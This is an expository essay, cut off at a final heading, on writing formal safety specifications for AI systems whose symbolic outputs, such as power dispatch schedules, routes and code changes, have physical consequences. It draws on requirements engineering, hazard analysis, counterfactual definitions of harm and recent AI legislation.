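# Safety specifications for AI systems that act through digital channels with physical consequences

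## Machine, interface and world

A safety specification states precisely what a system must never do or bring about, in a form that a person or a program can check the system against. Much of the research on such specifications for AI deals with systems that perceive their surroundings, such as a car that has to find pedestrians in a camera picture. Other AI systems only read and write records. A program that plans electricity generation issues a dispatch schedule, a table of how many megawatts each power plant should produce in each interval of the day. A navigation service issues a route, which is a list of road segments. A coding agent issues a change to a program, which deletes some lines and adds others. All three outputs consist of symbols that a computer can store, compare and test.

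The harms people want to prevent are physical. Generators following a schedule can overload a line, which may then trip and leave a district without power. Drivers following a route can fill a side street until an ambulance cannot get through. Servers running new code can cause an emergency call centre to stop receiving calls. The question is whether a guarantee about the symbols a system issues can also rule out these harms, and what else must be true for it to do so. Whether the system's incoming records are accurate, and whether a program does what its author wanted, are separate problems.

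### Why symbolic systems look like the easy case

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the traditional form of the task as M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P. For systems that react to their surroundings, practitioners often add a description of the environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P, which makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the same three inputs to a verifier. The verifier returns yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

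Systems that perceive are hard to specify formally. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing one "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes simulators as a way round the problem, explains why. To state formally that a car detected and avoided all pedestrians, one must know whether the image contains any and where they are, but the image is only a grid of numbers. A method that recovered this information without mistakes would already do the perception task that the specification was meant to check. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to a lack of definitions. A logical formula needs defined terms, and nobody has a complete definition of "pedestrian" over arrays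 of pixels.

A dispatch program receives its inputs as named quantities with units. The requirement "Generator 14 must not produce more than 300 megawatts in the interval that begins at 17:00" is an inequality between two numbers in a file, so specifying it does not require defining what a generator looks like. Similarly, a route is a path through a stored map, and code is written in a language with exact rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, observes that deterministic checks are strongest where state is structured, and nearly all the state in these systems is structured.

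*Soteria* (2026) treats an AI agent's actions as a trace, the sequence of its tool calls with their arguments and results, and writes each safety specification as a logical formula over traces. One of its examples requires any call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that looked up the same reservation. A short program can check this from the log, without any judgement or sensor.

This setting also resembles the settings where formal verification has its best record. Seshia and colleagues name device drivers and cache coherence protocols, the rules that keep a processor's several copies of the same data in agreement. The boundary between the system and its surroundings was well defined in those cases, so engineers could let the surroundings do anything within stated constraints and still get useful proofs. Allowing the same freedom around a car in rush-hour traffic produces so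 many spurious bug reports that the verification becomes useless.

For perception, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object, and leaving the perceiving component without an exact specification. The distance requirement concerns cars and objects on a road and does not refer to any learned component. The difficulty of specifying pixels therefore leads designers to specify what happens in the physical world. For a schedule or a route, a formal property of the output is readily available, so designers may be tempted to stop there and leave the physical effects unspecified.

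### Invariants, and two meanings of "safety"

The standard tool for proofs of this kind is the invariant, an assertion that stays true throughout a program's execution. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, illustrated it with two processes that share a buffer with room for b messages. A producer puts messages in and a consumer takes them out, each at its own unpredictable speed. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the invariant is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, meaning that the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. To prove it, one attaches an assertion to each point in each process, then shows that the assertions hold at the start and that any single step by either process, taken from a state where they hold, leads to another state where they hold. The invariant then follows for every possible ordering of the steps,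 without having to check each ordering, which nobody could do.

Lamport called a property which states that something will not happen a *safety property*, and contrasted it with a *liveness property*, which states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They take an execution σ to be an infinite sequence of program states and a property P to be a set of executions. P is a safety property if every execution outside it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can rescue:

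σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. The "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it.

In ordinary usage, a safe system must do more than satisfy safety properties. A system that does nothing satisfies all of them, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. A dispatch program that never issues a schedule would pass any test of the form "no schedule shall ever…", but the grid that depends on it would be in serious trouble.

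The other difference is in what the sequence records. "No blackout ever occurs" has the logical form of a safety property, since a blackout begins at some moment and no later event can change the fact that it happened. But it is a property of sequences in which blackouts can appear, and a log of submitted schedules doesn't record blackouts. Alpern and Schneider's sequences consist of program states, and Lamport, in a later retrospective, described safety as what the program is allowed to do. A proof over such sequences rules out bad program states, but whether it rules out anything else depends on facts that are not in the sequence. The *Soteria* rule has the same limit, because an agent can look up a reservation and then cancel it, in the approved order, and still cancel the wrong person's trip.

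The landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 shows the limit in practice. As Dickson recounts in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to establish that the onboard software would not fail through flaws internal to the software itself. They proved nothing about the descent. Dickson cites an analysis in which programming failures make up about a fifth of the total risk in Mars missions, and the tool left the other four fifths where they were. (The rover landed safely.)

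### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs about AI systems to their effects on the outside world. It uses "safety" in the broad sense current in AI, not in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Each AI system would come with quantitative guarantees built from three parts. A *world model* mathematically describes how the system affects the world outside it, including the uncertainty in that description. A *safety specification* mathematically describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or, where nobody can find one, a bound on the probability of a violation.

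Without a world model, a verifier can establish only *input-output* properties, which relate what a system receives to what it issues. People often want *input-outcome* properties, which relate what the system receives to what then happens. For example, "Whatever the demand forecast, no generator's scheduled output exceeds that generator's limit" is an input-output property, and a few lines of code can test it. "Whatever the demand forecast, no transmission line overheats once the plants follow the schedule" is an input-outcome property. Testing it requires a description of the network, of the flows that a given pattern of generation causes, and of how reliably the plants follow the schedule.

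The specification determines how much of the world the model must cover. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates code from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain classes of security vulnerability. The world model then consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do. It contains no physical things such as roads, wires or patients. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' far more demanding general definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and err towards including too much where feasible.

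Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a grid operator issues a new schedule every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step. The property should then hold for a full day with probability at least about 75%. The actual probability may be higher, since a modelling error need not lead to harm, but the example shows how quickly small modelling errors can weaken a guarantee even when the proof is correct.

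### W, R and S

Engineers who wrote ordinary software for lifts and telephone exchanges ran into the same gap decades earlier. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an account of it that is more exact about what each statement may refer to. Zave recalls that they were puzzled by basic matters such as control and the meaning of requirements, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these better. She summarizes their conclusion about requirements as "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

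The *machine* is the hardware and software being specified, including any AI component. The *world* is everything outside the machine that the machine can affect, including people, equipment and other software. (Jackson and Zave usually call it the environment.) The *interface* consists of the events and states that belong to both. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. Switching on the motor is an event in both the controlling computer and the motor switch, so it lies at the interface. A passenger giving up and leaving the lobby is an event only in the world. For the three AI systems, the interface includes the submitted schedule, the route on the driver's screen and the deployed build. From here on, a *trace* is the sequence of events at the interface.

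The boundary between machine and world depends on what one is building. Jackson notes that for developers of an operating system's kernel, the core that manages the rest, the other programs on the same computer are part of the world. A machine's world may therefore consist largely of software, which matters for AI systems that write code.

Jackson also explains why formal methods work well at the interface. People may disagree about whether one car hit another, but not about whether somebody pressed a particular key, because engineers designed the keyboard to make key presses unambiguous. They have already formalised the interface. In the rest of the world, a formal term needs what Jackson calls a designation, an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to, and every such rule has hard cases.

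In 2000 Jackson and Zave, with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter, condensed the framework into *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. Its example is a patient monitor. A nurse has to know if a patient's heart stops. A sensor picks up sounds from the patient's chest, and a computer can sound a buzzer at the nurses' station. The heartbeat and the nurse are in the world, beyond the interface. The chest sound and the buzzer are both at the interface, but the world controls the sound and the machine controls the buzzer. The computer's stored copy of the sensor data is private to the machine.

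Three statements describe the job:

- The *requirement*, R, states what should hold in the world: if the patient's heart stops, a nurse gets a warning.
- The *domain assumption*, W, states how the world behaves whatever the machine does: when a heart stops, the sound from the chest stays below a certain level for a certain time, and there is always a nurse close enough to hear the buzzer.
- The *interface specification*, S, states how the machine behaves: if the sound stays below that level for that time, the buzzer sounds.

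R and W may mention any event of the world, at the interface or beyond it. S may mention only the interface, which for the monitor means chest sounds and buzzes. Whoever specifies the machine then owes a proof that, for every possible course of events,

W ∧ S ⇒ R

or, in words, W and S together imply R. For the monitor the argument is short. The heart stops; by W the sensor registers silence; by S the buzzer sounds; by W a nurse hears it. Jackson insists that R must follow from the other two by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. If the argument turns out to need another fact, that fact belongs in W, where people can inspect it.

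The argument uses the assumptions in W at two points, first to connect the world to the machine's input and then to connect its output to the outcome people care about. Suppose the hospital replaced the microphone with a perfectly reliable data field that reads "heart stopped". The proof would no longer need the assumption about chest sounds, but it would still need the assumption about the nurse, unchanged. An AI system with symbolic inputs is in the same position as this improved monitor. If its records are accurate, the proof needs no assumptions about its inputs, but it needs just as many as before about the effects of its outputs.

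Designers have failed to account for the link between a machine's commands and their physical effects before, with grave results. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which a misleading control panel contributed. The panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, so it showed the command rather than the valve's actual position.

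An implication of this form has a well-known loophole. If W and S contradict each other, no course of events satisfies both, so the implication is true whatever R is. Suppose W includes the assumption that the buzzer sounds at most once a night, while S requires a buzz for every silent chest. On a night with two cardiac arrests, nothing can satisfy both, so the "proof" covers that night for any R, including that no patient ever dies. The reference model closes the loophole with a consistency condition. For any behaviour of the world at the interface that W allows, S must leave the machine something it can do, and whatever S lets the machine do must be compatible with W. The W in this example fails the condition because it restricts the buzzer, which the machine controls.

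The condition catches only contradictions. "There is always a nurse close enough to hear" is consistent, but it is false on a short-staffed night. How far one can rely on W depends on the kinds of statement it contains. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that tend to hold (his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°) and from expectations, which prescribe behaviour to people or equipment that the machine cannot enforce. The assumption about the nurse mixes hypothesis and expectation, as does any assumption a navigation service makes about how many drivers will take the suggested turn. The division of power among the lines of a grid follows from physics, but the claim that each plant will produce what the schedule assigns to it does not.

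For some requirements, no S exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to formalise, but no program can satisfy it in a conventional lift, which cannot detect which passenger pressed which button or which one has left. The customer needs different equipment in the lift, which Jackson classes as engineering of the environment, outside software development.

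The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a handout for a software course, takes its definitions of machine, environment, requirement and specification directly from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson.

### The zoo turnstile

The step from R to S is easier to see in a turnstile example than in the patient monitor. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through this example nearly in full. A zoo needs software to control a turnstile that has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electrical lock. To enter, a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position. The barrier then returns to its starting position by itself, gently pushing the visitor into the zoo. When the lock is on, nobody can move the barrier as far as the intermediate position. Jackson and Zave begin by listing the relevant events.

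| Event | What happens | Who controls it | At the interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A valid coin goes into the slot | World | Yes |
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position | World | Yes |
| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry | World | No |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Machine | Yes |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Machine | Yes |

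The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants the machine to let in anyone who has paid. Payments and entries need not alternate, because a teacher may put in coins for a whole class and then send the children through. So the wish about payment becomes a comparison of running totals. If Enter# and Coin# are the numbers of entries and coins so far, then at all times

Enter# ≤ Coin#

A programmer cannot implement this as it stands. The turnstile sends no signal when a visitor enters, so the machine has nothing to count. It can count coins but cannot make anyone insert one. Jackson and Zave turn these obstacles into general rules. A specification may mention only events at the interface, may constrain only events that the machine controls, and must state its conditions only in terms of past events. They derive a specification that obeys these rules from the inequality, using a fact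 about the turnstile at nearly every step.

1. *From entries to pushes.* Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push: nobody can enter without pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered. The number of entries therefore always equals the number of pushes or falls one short of it, which gives Push# − 1 ≤ Enter# ≤ Push#. If the machine can maintain Push# ≤ Coin#, the zoo's inequality follows. The new condition is stricter than the one the zoo asked for, and it has to be, because after a push the machine can no longer stop the entry.

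2. *From a total to a moment.* To maintain Push# ≤ Coin#, the machine must see to it that whenever the two numbers are equal, no further push occurs until another coin has arrived.

3. *From pushes to locks.* The machine does not control pushes either. But if lock and unlock signals alternate, starting with an unlock, a push can occur only after an unlock and before the next lock. What the turnstile would do with two unlock signals in a row is unknown; it might ignore the extra one, or it might break. So S first requires the machine to keep the signals alternating. It then forbids the machine to unlock a locked turnstile while pushes equal coins, and requires it to lock an unlocked one when they become equal.

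4. *From "in time" to a number.* The lock must come before the next push. Hydraulic damping in the barrier guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 milliseconds more before anyone can push again. Successive pushes are thus at least 760 milliseconds apart, and that is the machine's time limit. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses some of the interval to wait, since another coin may arrive and make the locking unnecessary.

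The wish to admit paying visitors similarly translates into two requirements for the machine. It must not lock the turnstile while a coin is in credit, and it must unlock a locked turnstile within 250 milliseconds when a coin is in credit.

The final specification, S, consists of rules about coins, pushes, locks and unlocks, and no longer includes entries. W consists of facts about the alternation of pushes and entries, the effect of the lock, and the two damping times. Jackson and Zave state that W and S together entail both of the zoo's requirements, but they concede that their steps are too informal to count as a proof.

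The 760-millisecond figure shows how the specification depends on W. A reader given only the rule "lock within 760 milliseconds" could check any trace against it but could not tell whether the number was right, because that depends on the hydraulics. Suppose the damper wears out and impatient visitors can push 300 milliseconds apart. A machine that waits half a second before it locks still meets its specification, and its program has no bug, but two people get in on one coin. In this case the log would at least show an extra push afterwards, because the turnstile happens to report pushes, though it does not report entries.

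A specification can also fail when every statement is true. Suppose two small children squeeze through the turnstile on a single push. The definition in the table counts this as one entry because the barrier was pushed all the way through once. Entries therefore do not exceed coins, and the requirement holds, but the zoo is short one admission fee. Jackson and Zave recognize that much depends on the initial choice of events. They ask whether the requirement is really about controlling a turnstile, admitting and excluding visitors, the zoo's profitability, or the profits of the company that owns the zoo, which might do best to sell the site. Their remedy is to list the events first, so that everybody knows which part of the world the requirement is about. Logic can show what follows from that list, but not whether "Enter" was the right event to include.

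## Hazard, harm and social outcome

The zoo had to decide whether its rule was about pushes, entries or profits. Anyone who specifies a dispatch program faces the same choice over a longer chain of events, in which the program issues a schedule, a line overheats, a district loses power, and a patient dies when a ventilator stops. A safety property could refer to any of these events. It could also compare what happened with what would have happened if the program had acted differently, since the patient might have lost power that evening anyway. Safety engineers call the overheating line a hazard and the death a loss. Philosophers have studied the comparison in their work on harm.

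### Losses and hazards

The engineering definitions come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous behaviour in a design during development. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the *loss*, which involves something of value to a stakeholder. Losses include death, injury, pollution, leaks of sensitive information and interruptions of power generation. The stakeholders decide which losses the analysis should cover.

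A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even if the wind carries it out to sea and nobody suffers a loss, because a different wind would have carried it into a town.

Engineers specify hazards because they cannot control everything that turns a hazard into a loss. Deaths after an accident at a nuclear plant depend on the release of radioactive material, the distance to the closest city, and the wind. The plant's designers can control only the release. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that designers have some control over, and preventing dangerous states inside it. A system in this sense usually includes more than the machine. For a grid operator, it includes the dispatch program, the plants that follow its schedule, and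 the lines that carry the power.

Not every risky state is a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss, but nobody wants to prevent it, so it is not a hazard. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and the hazard is that the vehicle comes too close to an obstacle. The definitions might apply to the three AI systems as follows.

| Machine | Hazard | Condition in the environment | Loss |
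|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch program | A line carries more current than its rating | A hot, still evening on which the line cannot cool | A district loses power |
| Navigation service | Queuing cars fill a side street | An ambulance needs that street | A patient dies waiting |
| Coding agent | Servers at an emergency call centre reject valid calls | Somebody's house is on fire | The fire brigade arrives too late |

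Writing the requirement R about the hazard, in the second column, shortens the argument that the domain assumptions W and the specification S together guarantee R. The assumptions must still connect the schedule to the current in the line, but they no longer have to cover the weather or the ambulance. The hazard is closer to the interface than the loss is, but still beyond it, because a schedule lists megawatts per plant and contains no line currents. Specifying the hazard also makes the rule stricter, since it forbids overloads even on cool evenings when the line would have survived them.

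### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, the handbook's first author, has long argued that software on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she points out that software cannot catch fire or explode. It releases bits, which something else turns into physical effects. She writes that the software that tracked the Ariane 4 rocket's position was safe in that launcher, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

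Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its own specification, and engineers can establish it for a valve on a bench. Safety is an *emergent* property, which exists only at the level of the whole system, so whether a valve is safe depends on the plant it is in. Parts that all work as specified can therefore cause an accident together. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, neither the legs nor the software failed. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines before it had.

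The column's point about physical energy fits some machines better than others. A call centre that rejects calls releases no energy, and the harm comes from help that never arrives. Leveson says only that physical energy is "usually" necessary, and her conclusion doesn't depend on it. The effect of a rejected call depends on whether a neighbouring centre picks it up, which nobody can learn from the call centre's code.

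Her position allows constraints on software. Engineers can usually trace a system hazard to the behaviour of particular components and then constrain that behaviour. But she denies that they can infer a system is safe because each component looks safe in isolation.

### Harm as a comparison

A hazard is a fact about one state of affairs. Harm, on the most widely accepted philosophical account, compares two. The *counterfactual comparative account* holds that an act harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They replace "had nobody performed it" with a stated *default action*, which might be a placebo in a drug trial or the standard treatment in a negligence case. If U is a person's utility, a number for how well off they are, then in the simplest case

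harm = max{0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome)}

When the outcome under the default is uncertain, harm is averaged over the possible outcomes, given what actually happened. Benefit is calculated the same way, with the two utilities swapped.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients compared with no treatment, while treatment 1 harms none.

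Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* d, a level of well-being that the person could expect, in place of a default action. On their definition an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: the actual outcome is worse for the person than d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative event, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

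The event *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds:

- H3: the alternative event would not in fact have led to something even worse.

The word "caused" in H2 has a technical meaning. To test whether an event caused an outcome, we ask what would have happened without the event, but we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. This handles pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome before another can. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so a simple comparison of the two outcomes shows no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

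### Cutting 10,000 homes to save a million

Suppose a grid is short of power one evening, and a region of one million homes will go dark unless the operator acts. The operator prevents this by cutting supply to 10,000 homes. Of these, 7,000 are inside the region. The other 3,000 are in a neighbouring district whose own power plant would have kept them supplied, and cutting them off frees some of that plant's output for the region.

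A plain outcome rule depends only on which homes lose power. Both the cut and doing nothing violate the rule "no home may lose power", so it gives the operator no guidance. Under the rule "as few dark homes as possible", the cut is better because it leaves 10,000 homes without power instead of 1,000,000. A different cut that took all 10,000 homes from inside the region would be equally acceptable under this rule if it also prevented the collapse.

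The counterfactual rule treats these two plans differently. If the default is to do nothing, and a home's utility is 1 with power and 0 without, the operator's cut harms the 3,000 homes, makes no difference to the 7,000 and benefits 993,000. A plan that cut off only homes inside the region would harm nobody and benefit 990,000. Both plans leave 990,000 more homes with power than doing nothing would, just as the two treatments save equally many patients.

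| | 7,000 homes inside the region | 3,000 homes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | Dark | Supplied |
| After the cut | Dark | Dark |
| Plain outcome rule | Counts all 7,000 | Counts all 3,000 |
| Richens and colleagues, default of doing nothing | No harm | Harm |
| Beckers and colleagues, default utility of having power | Harm | Harm |

The definitions disagree about the 7,000 homes because the cut pre-empted the regional collapse, just as the heart attack pre-empted the cannonball. If we hold fixed that the collapse never happened and remove the cut, these homes have power. For such cases, Richens and colleagues also offer a more complicated version of their measure that tracks harm along particular causal paths.

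The verdicts change again if the cut lasts two hours and the collapse would have lasted twenty. By the simple comparison, the 7,000 now benefit. On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the cut still harms them, but no longer strictly, because without it they would have fared worse. Likewise, a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash harms him but not strictly. The driver might answer that the car could have alerted him instead. If that would have let him avoid both crashes, the car strictly harmed him. A household inside the region could similarly argue that the operator should have asked a steelworks to shut down. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes.

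If the mixed plan were the only one available, a rule that forbids all harm would forbid the cut because of the 3,000 homes, and a million homes would go dark, which is absurd. Under the default-action definition, that blackout would count as harmless, because the default action never harms anybody. Richens and colleagues avoid this by subtracting λ times the harm from the total utility, where λ expresses how averse one is to causing harm. In this example, the cut is still the better choice if λ is below 330 (990,000 divided by 3,000).

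### Why one trace cannot show harm

The trace for that evening contains an order to disconnect 10,000 homes. The harm from that order depends partly on how many of the homes would have lost power anyway, and the trace would be the same whether all of them would have or none. Meters in every home would not show this either, because they record only what happened after the cut.

Statistics over many evenings do not establish harm either. In the medical example, half of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. From these rates alone, the treatment could be harming anywhere from none to 20% of patients. No trial can narrow this range by itself, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Richens and colleagues show that determining harm requires a causal model, which describes how each outcome arises from the action and the circumstances.

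They also prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average and harm people less. An operator could, for example, add a penalty for cutting off homes in the neighbouring district, but this would work only until somebody built a new line that moved the boundary of the region at risk.

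Alpern and Schneider treat safety properties as sets of executions, so whether an execution satisfies a property depends on that execution alone. Harm depends on how an execution compares with another that did not happen, so checking for harm requires a model to supply the alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. They say a rule that an AI system must never take an action that harms a human needs formal definitions of harm and causation, as well as a world model.

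### Compared with doing nothing

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds tools for writing and checking such specifications. The programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives as an example of a specification an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". That phrase has two possible readings:

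1. P(bad outcome if the system acts) − P(bad outcome if it does nothing) ≤ ε
2. P(the outcome is bad if the system acts and would have been fine if it did nothing) ≤ ε

Treatment 2 passes under the first reading for any ε, since it lowers mortality from 50% to 20%. It passes under the second only if ε is at least 10%. The first reading is easier to check because one can estimate both probabilities separately from trials. The second matches the counterfactual account of harm, but checking it requires a causal model.

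Doing nothing also works better as a baseline for some systems than for others. For a coding agent, it means leaving the old version running. For a dispatch program, it means issuing no schedule, and since nearly any schedule is better than none, many bad schedules would pass the comparison. A stricter baseline would be the schedule the operator's existing software would have issued.

Standard practice also has a weakness as a baseline. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. Because the doctor took the default action, a definition that uses that action as the baseline doesn't count the reaction as harm, which they consider wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harm where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute except in models with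 few variables. Beckers and colleagues concede that the general problem is intractable but expect the models that matter in practice to be small. That seems plausible for a model of a car and a fence, but less so for one of a power grid with thousands of lines.

### Thin harms and disputed baselines

The victims of a blackout are easier to count than those of a small delay spread across many people. Suppose a navigation service sends 500 drivers through a residential area, which saves each driver three minutes and delays each of 2,000 residents by thirty seconds. A rule based on total delay would allow the route, because the drivers save 1,500 minutes in total and the residents lose 1,000. Under a strict counterfactual rule, the route harms 2,000 people, each by an amount that few would notice. If the default utility allows for ordinary variation in traffic, the same route harms nobody. But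 thirty seconds on each of 250 working days adds up to more than two hours a year, which a test applied to one day's routes would never detect.

The residents and the service may also disagree about the baseline. The residents compare their street with how it was before the app existed, while the service might reply that a public road is open to everyone and that nobody was entitled to an empty one. Beckers and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causes and effects are the same in both places, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what the parties disagree about.

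Losing access to a service raises the same difficulty. Suppose a coding agent simplifies a clinic's booking site, and 200 patients with old phones can no longer make appointments. The change harmed them if the baseline is the access they had last week. But if the clinic never promised to support old phones, it can say that it merely stopped providing a benefit. Another of the examples, about a golfer who decides not to give away a set of clubs, supports the view that the patients were harmed. Keeping the clubs does no harm to a friend who had no reason to expect them, but it does harm a caddy who has received a set every season for years.

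Someone has to choose these baselines before a verifier can use them. Ammann's thesis treats the choice as an open research problem, including how people with different attitudes to risk could deliberate over specifications and how to combine their preferences.

### Outcomes in law

Legislators have also written definitions in terms of outcomes. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definition SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

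- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A log of schedules is not enough to determine whether an incident meets this definition. A two-hour power cut would probably not count as an irreversible disruption, but the death of a patient on a home ventilator would if the AI system led to it, even indirectly. The definition names no baseline, so it is unclear how to treat a patient who would have lost power anyway. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, and the European Commission has published draft guidance to clarify them.

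The duties tied to this definition are taking effect in stages. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including AI in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

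California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" by both outcome and conduct. The outcome is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model (one of the most heavily trained general-purpose models) materially contributes. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A mistaken dispatch schedule that blacked out a city would not meet this definition, however many people died, unless the model had also done one of these things. The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that accumulates through many small delays.

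## The argument that a safety property must mention the world

The deaths and damaged property in these statutes do not appear in any log of commands. There is an argument that a safety property has to refer to such things even when the machine only issues symbols:

1. The machine affects people only through the symbols it issues.
2. What people want to exclude is a state of the world.
3. The same trace can be harmless in one world and harmful in another.
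4. Therefore no condition on traces alone states what people want to exclude.

Each premise has a serious objection. One example is enough to test them all.

### Energise line 7

Suppose a program operates the switches on a regional grid, and its command "energise line 7" closes a switch that puts the line under voltage. On Monday the line is clear, and the command restores power to a village. On Tuesday a repair crew is touching the conductor, and the same command kills them. The program's traces for the two days are identical up to and including the command. A protective device may trip on Tuesday and leave an entry in the log, but too late to save the crew.

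The program has no bug. On both days the command was well formed, the load was within the line's rating, and the switch closed when commanded. Any rule that depends only on the trace must therefore either permit both commands or forbid both.

*Problems, Solutions and Requirements* (Jackson, 2008) retells a story from Manfred Broy with the same structure. A carmaker wanted a parking brake that the driver sets with a button and that releases by itself when the driver presses the accelerator. A test driver came back to the factory, stopped in front of the gates, set the brake and got out to open them. While he was opening them, the brake released and the car moved. Whether releasing the brake is dangerous depends on whether the driver is in the seat or standing in front of the car.

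### Effects that bypass the interface

The first premise is doubtful for real computers, which are physical objects as well as processors of symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row, which the program has no permission to change. If the grid program shared a computer with the software that drives the switches, a flipped bit could put line 7 under voltage without any command in the trace.

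One could defend the premise by widening the interface to include every channel, even memory disturbances. But whether the list of channels is complete is then a question about hardware, and no trace can settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposed remedy, a hierarchy of specifications that goes down to the physical level. At the bottom are simple devices, such as sensors and memory, with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and a protocol that reveals tampering.

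People also react to a machine's presence, not only to its particular outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them. Similarly, a repair crew that has worked with a faultless program for a year might take less care.

None of this helps someone who wants to specify safety by traces alone. If the machine can hurt people through channels that the trace omits, a condition on traces rules out even less than it seemed to. The first premise is best read as a concession that gives defenders of interface-level rules their most favourable case, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

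### Harms that seem to happen at the interface

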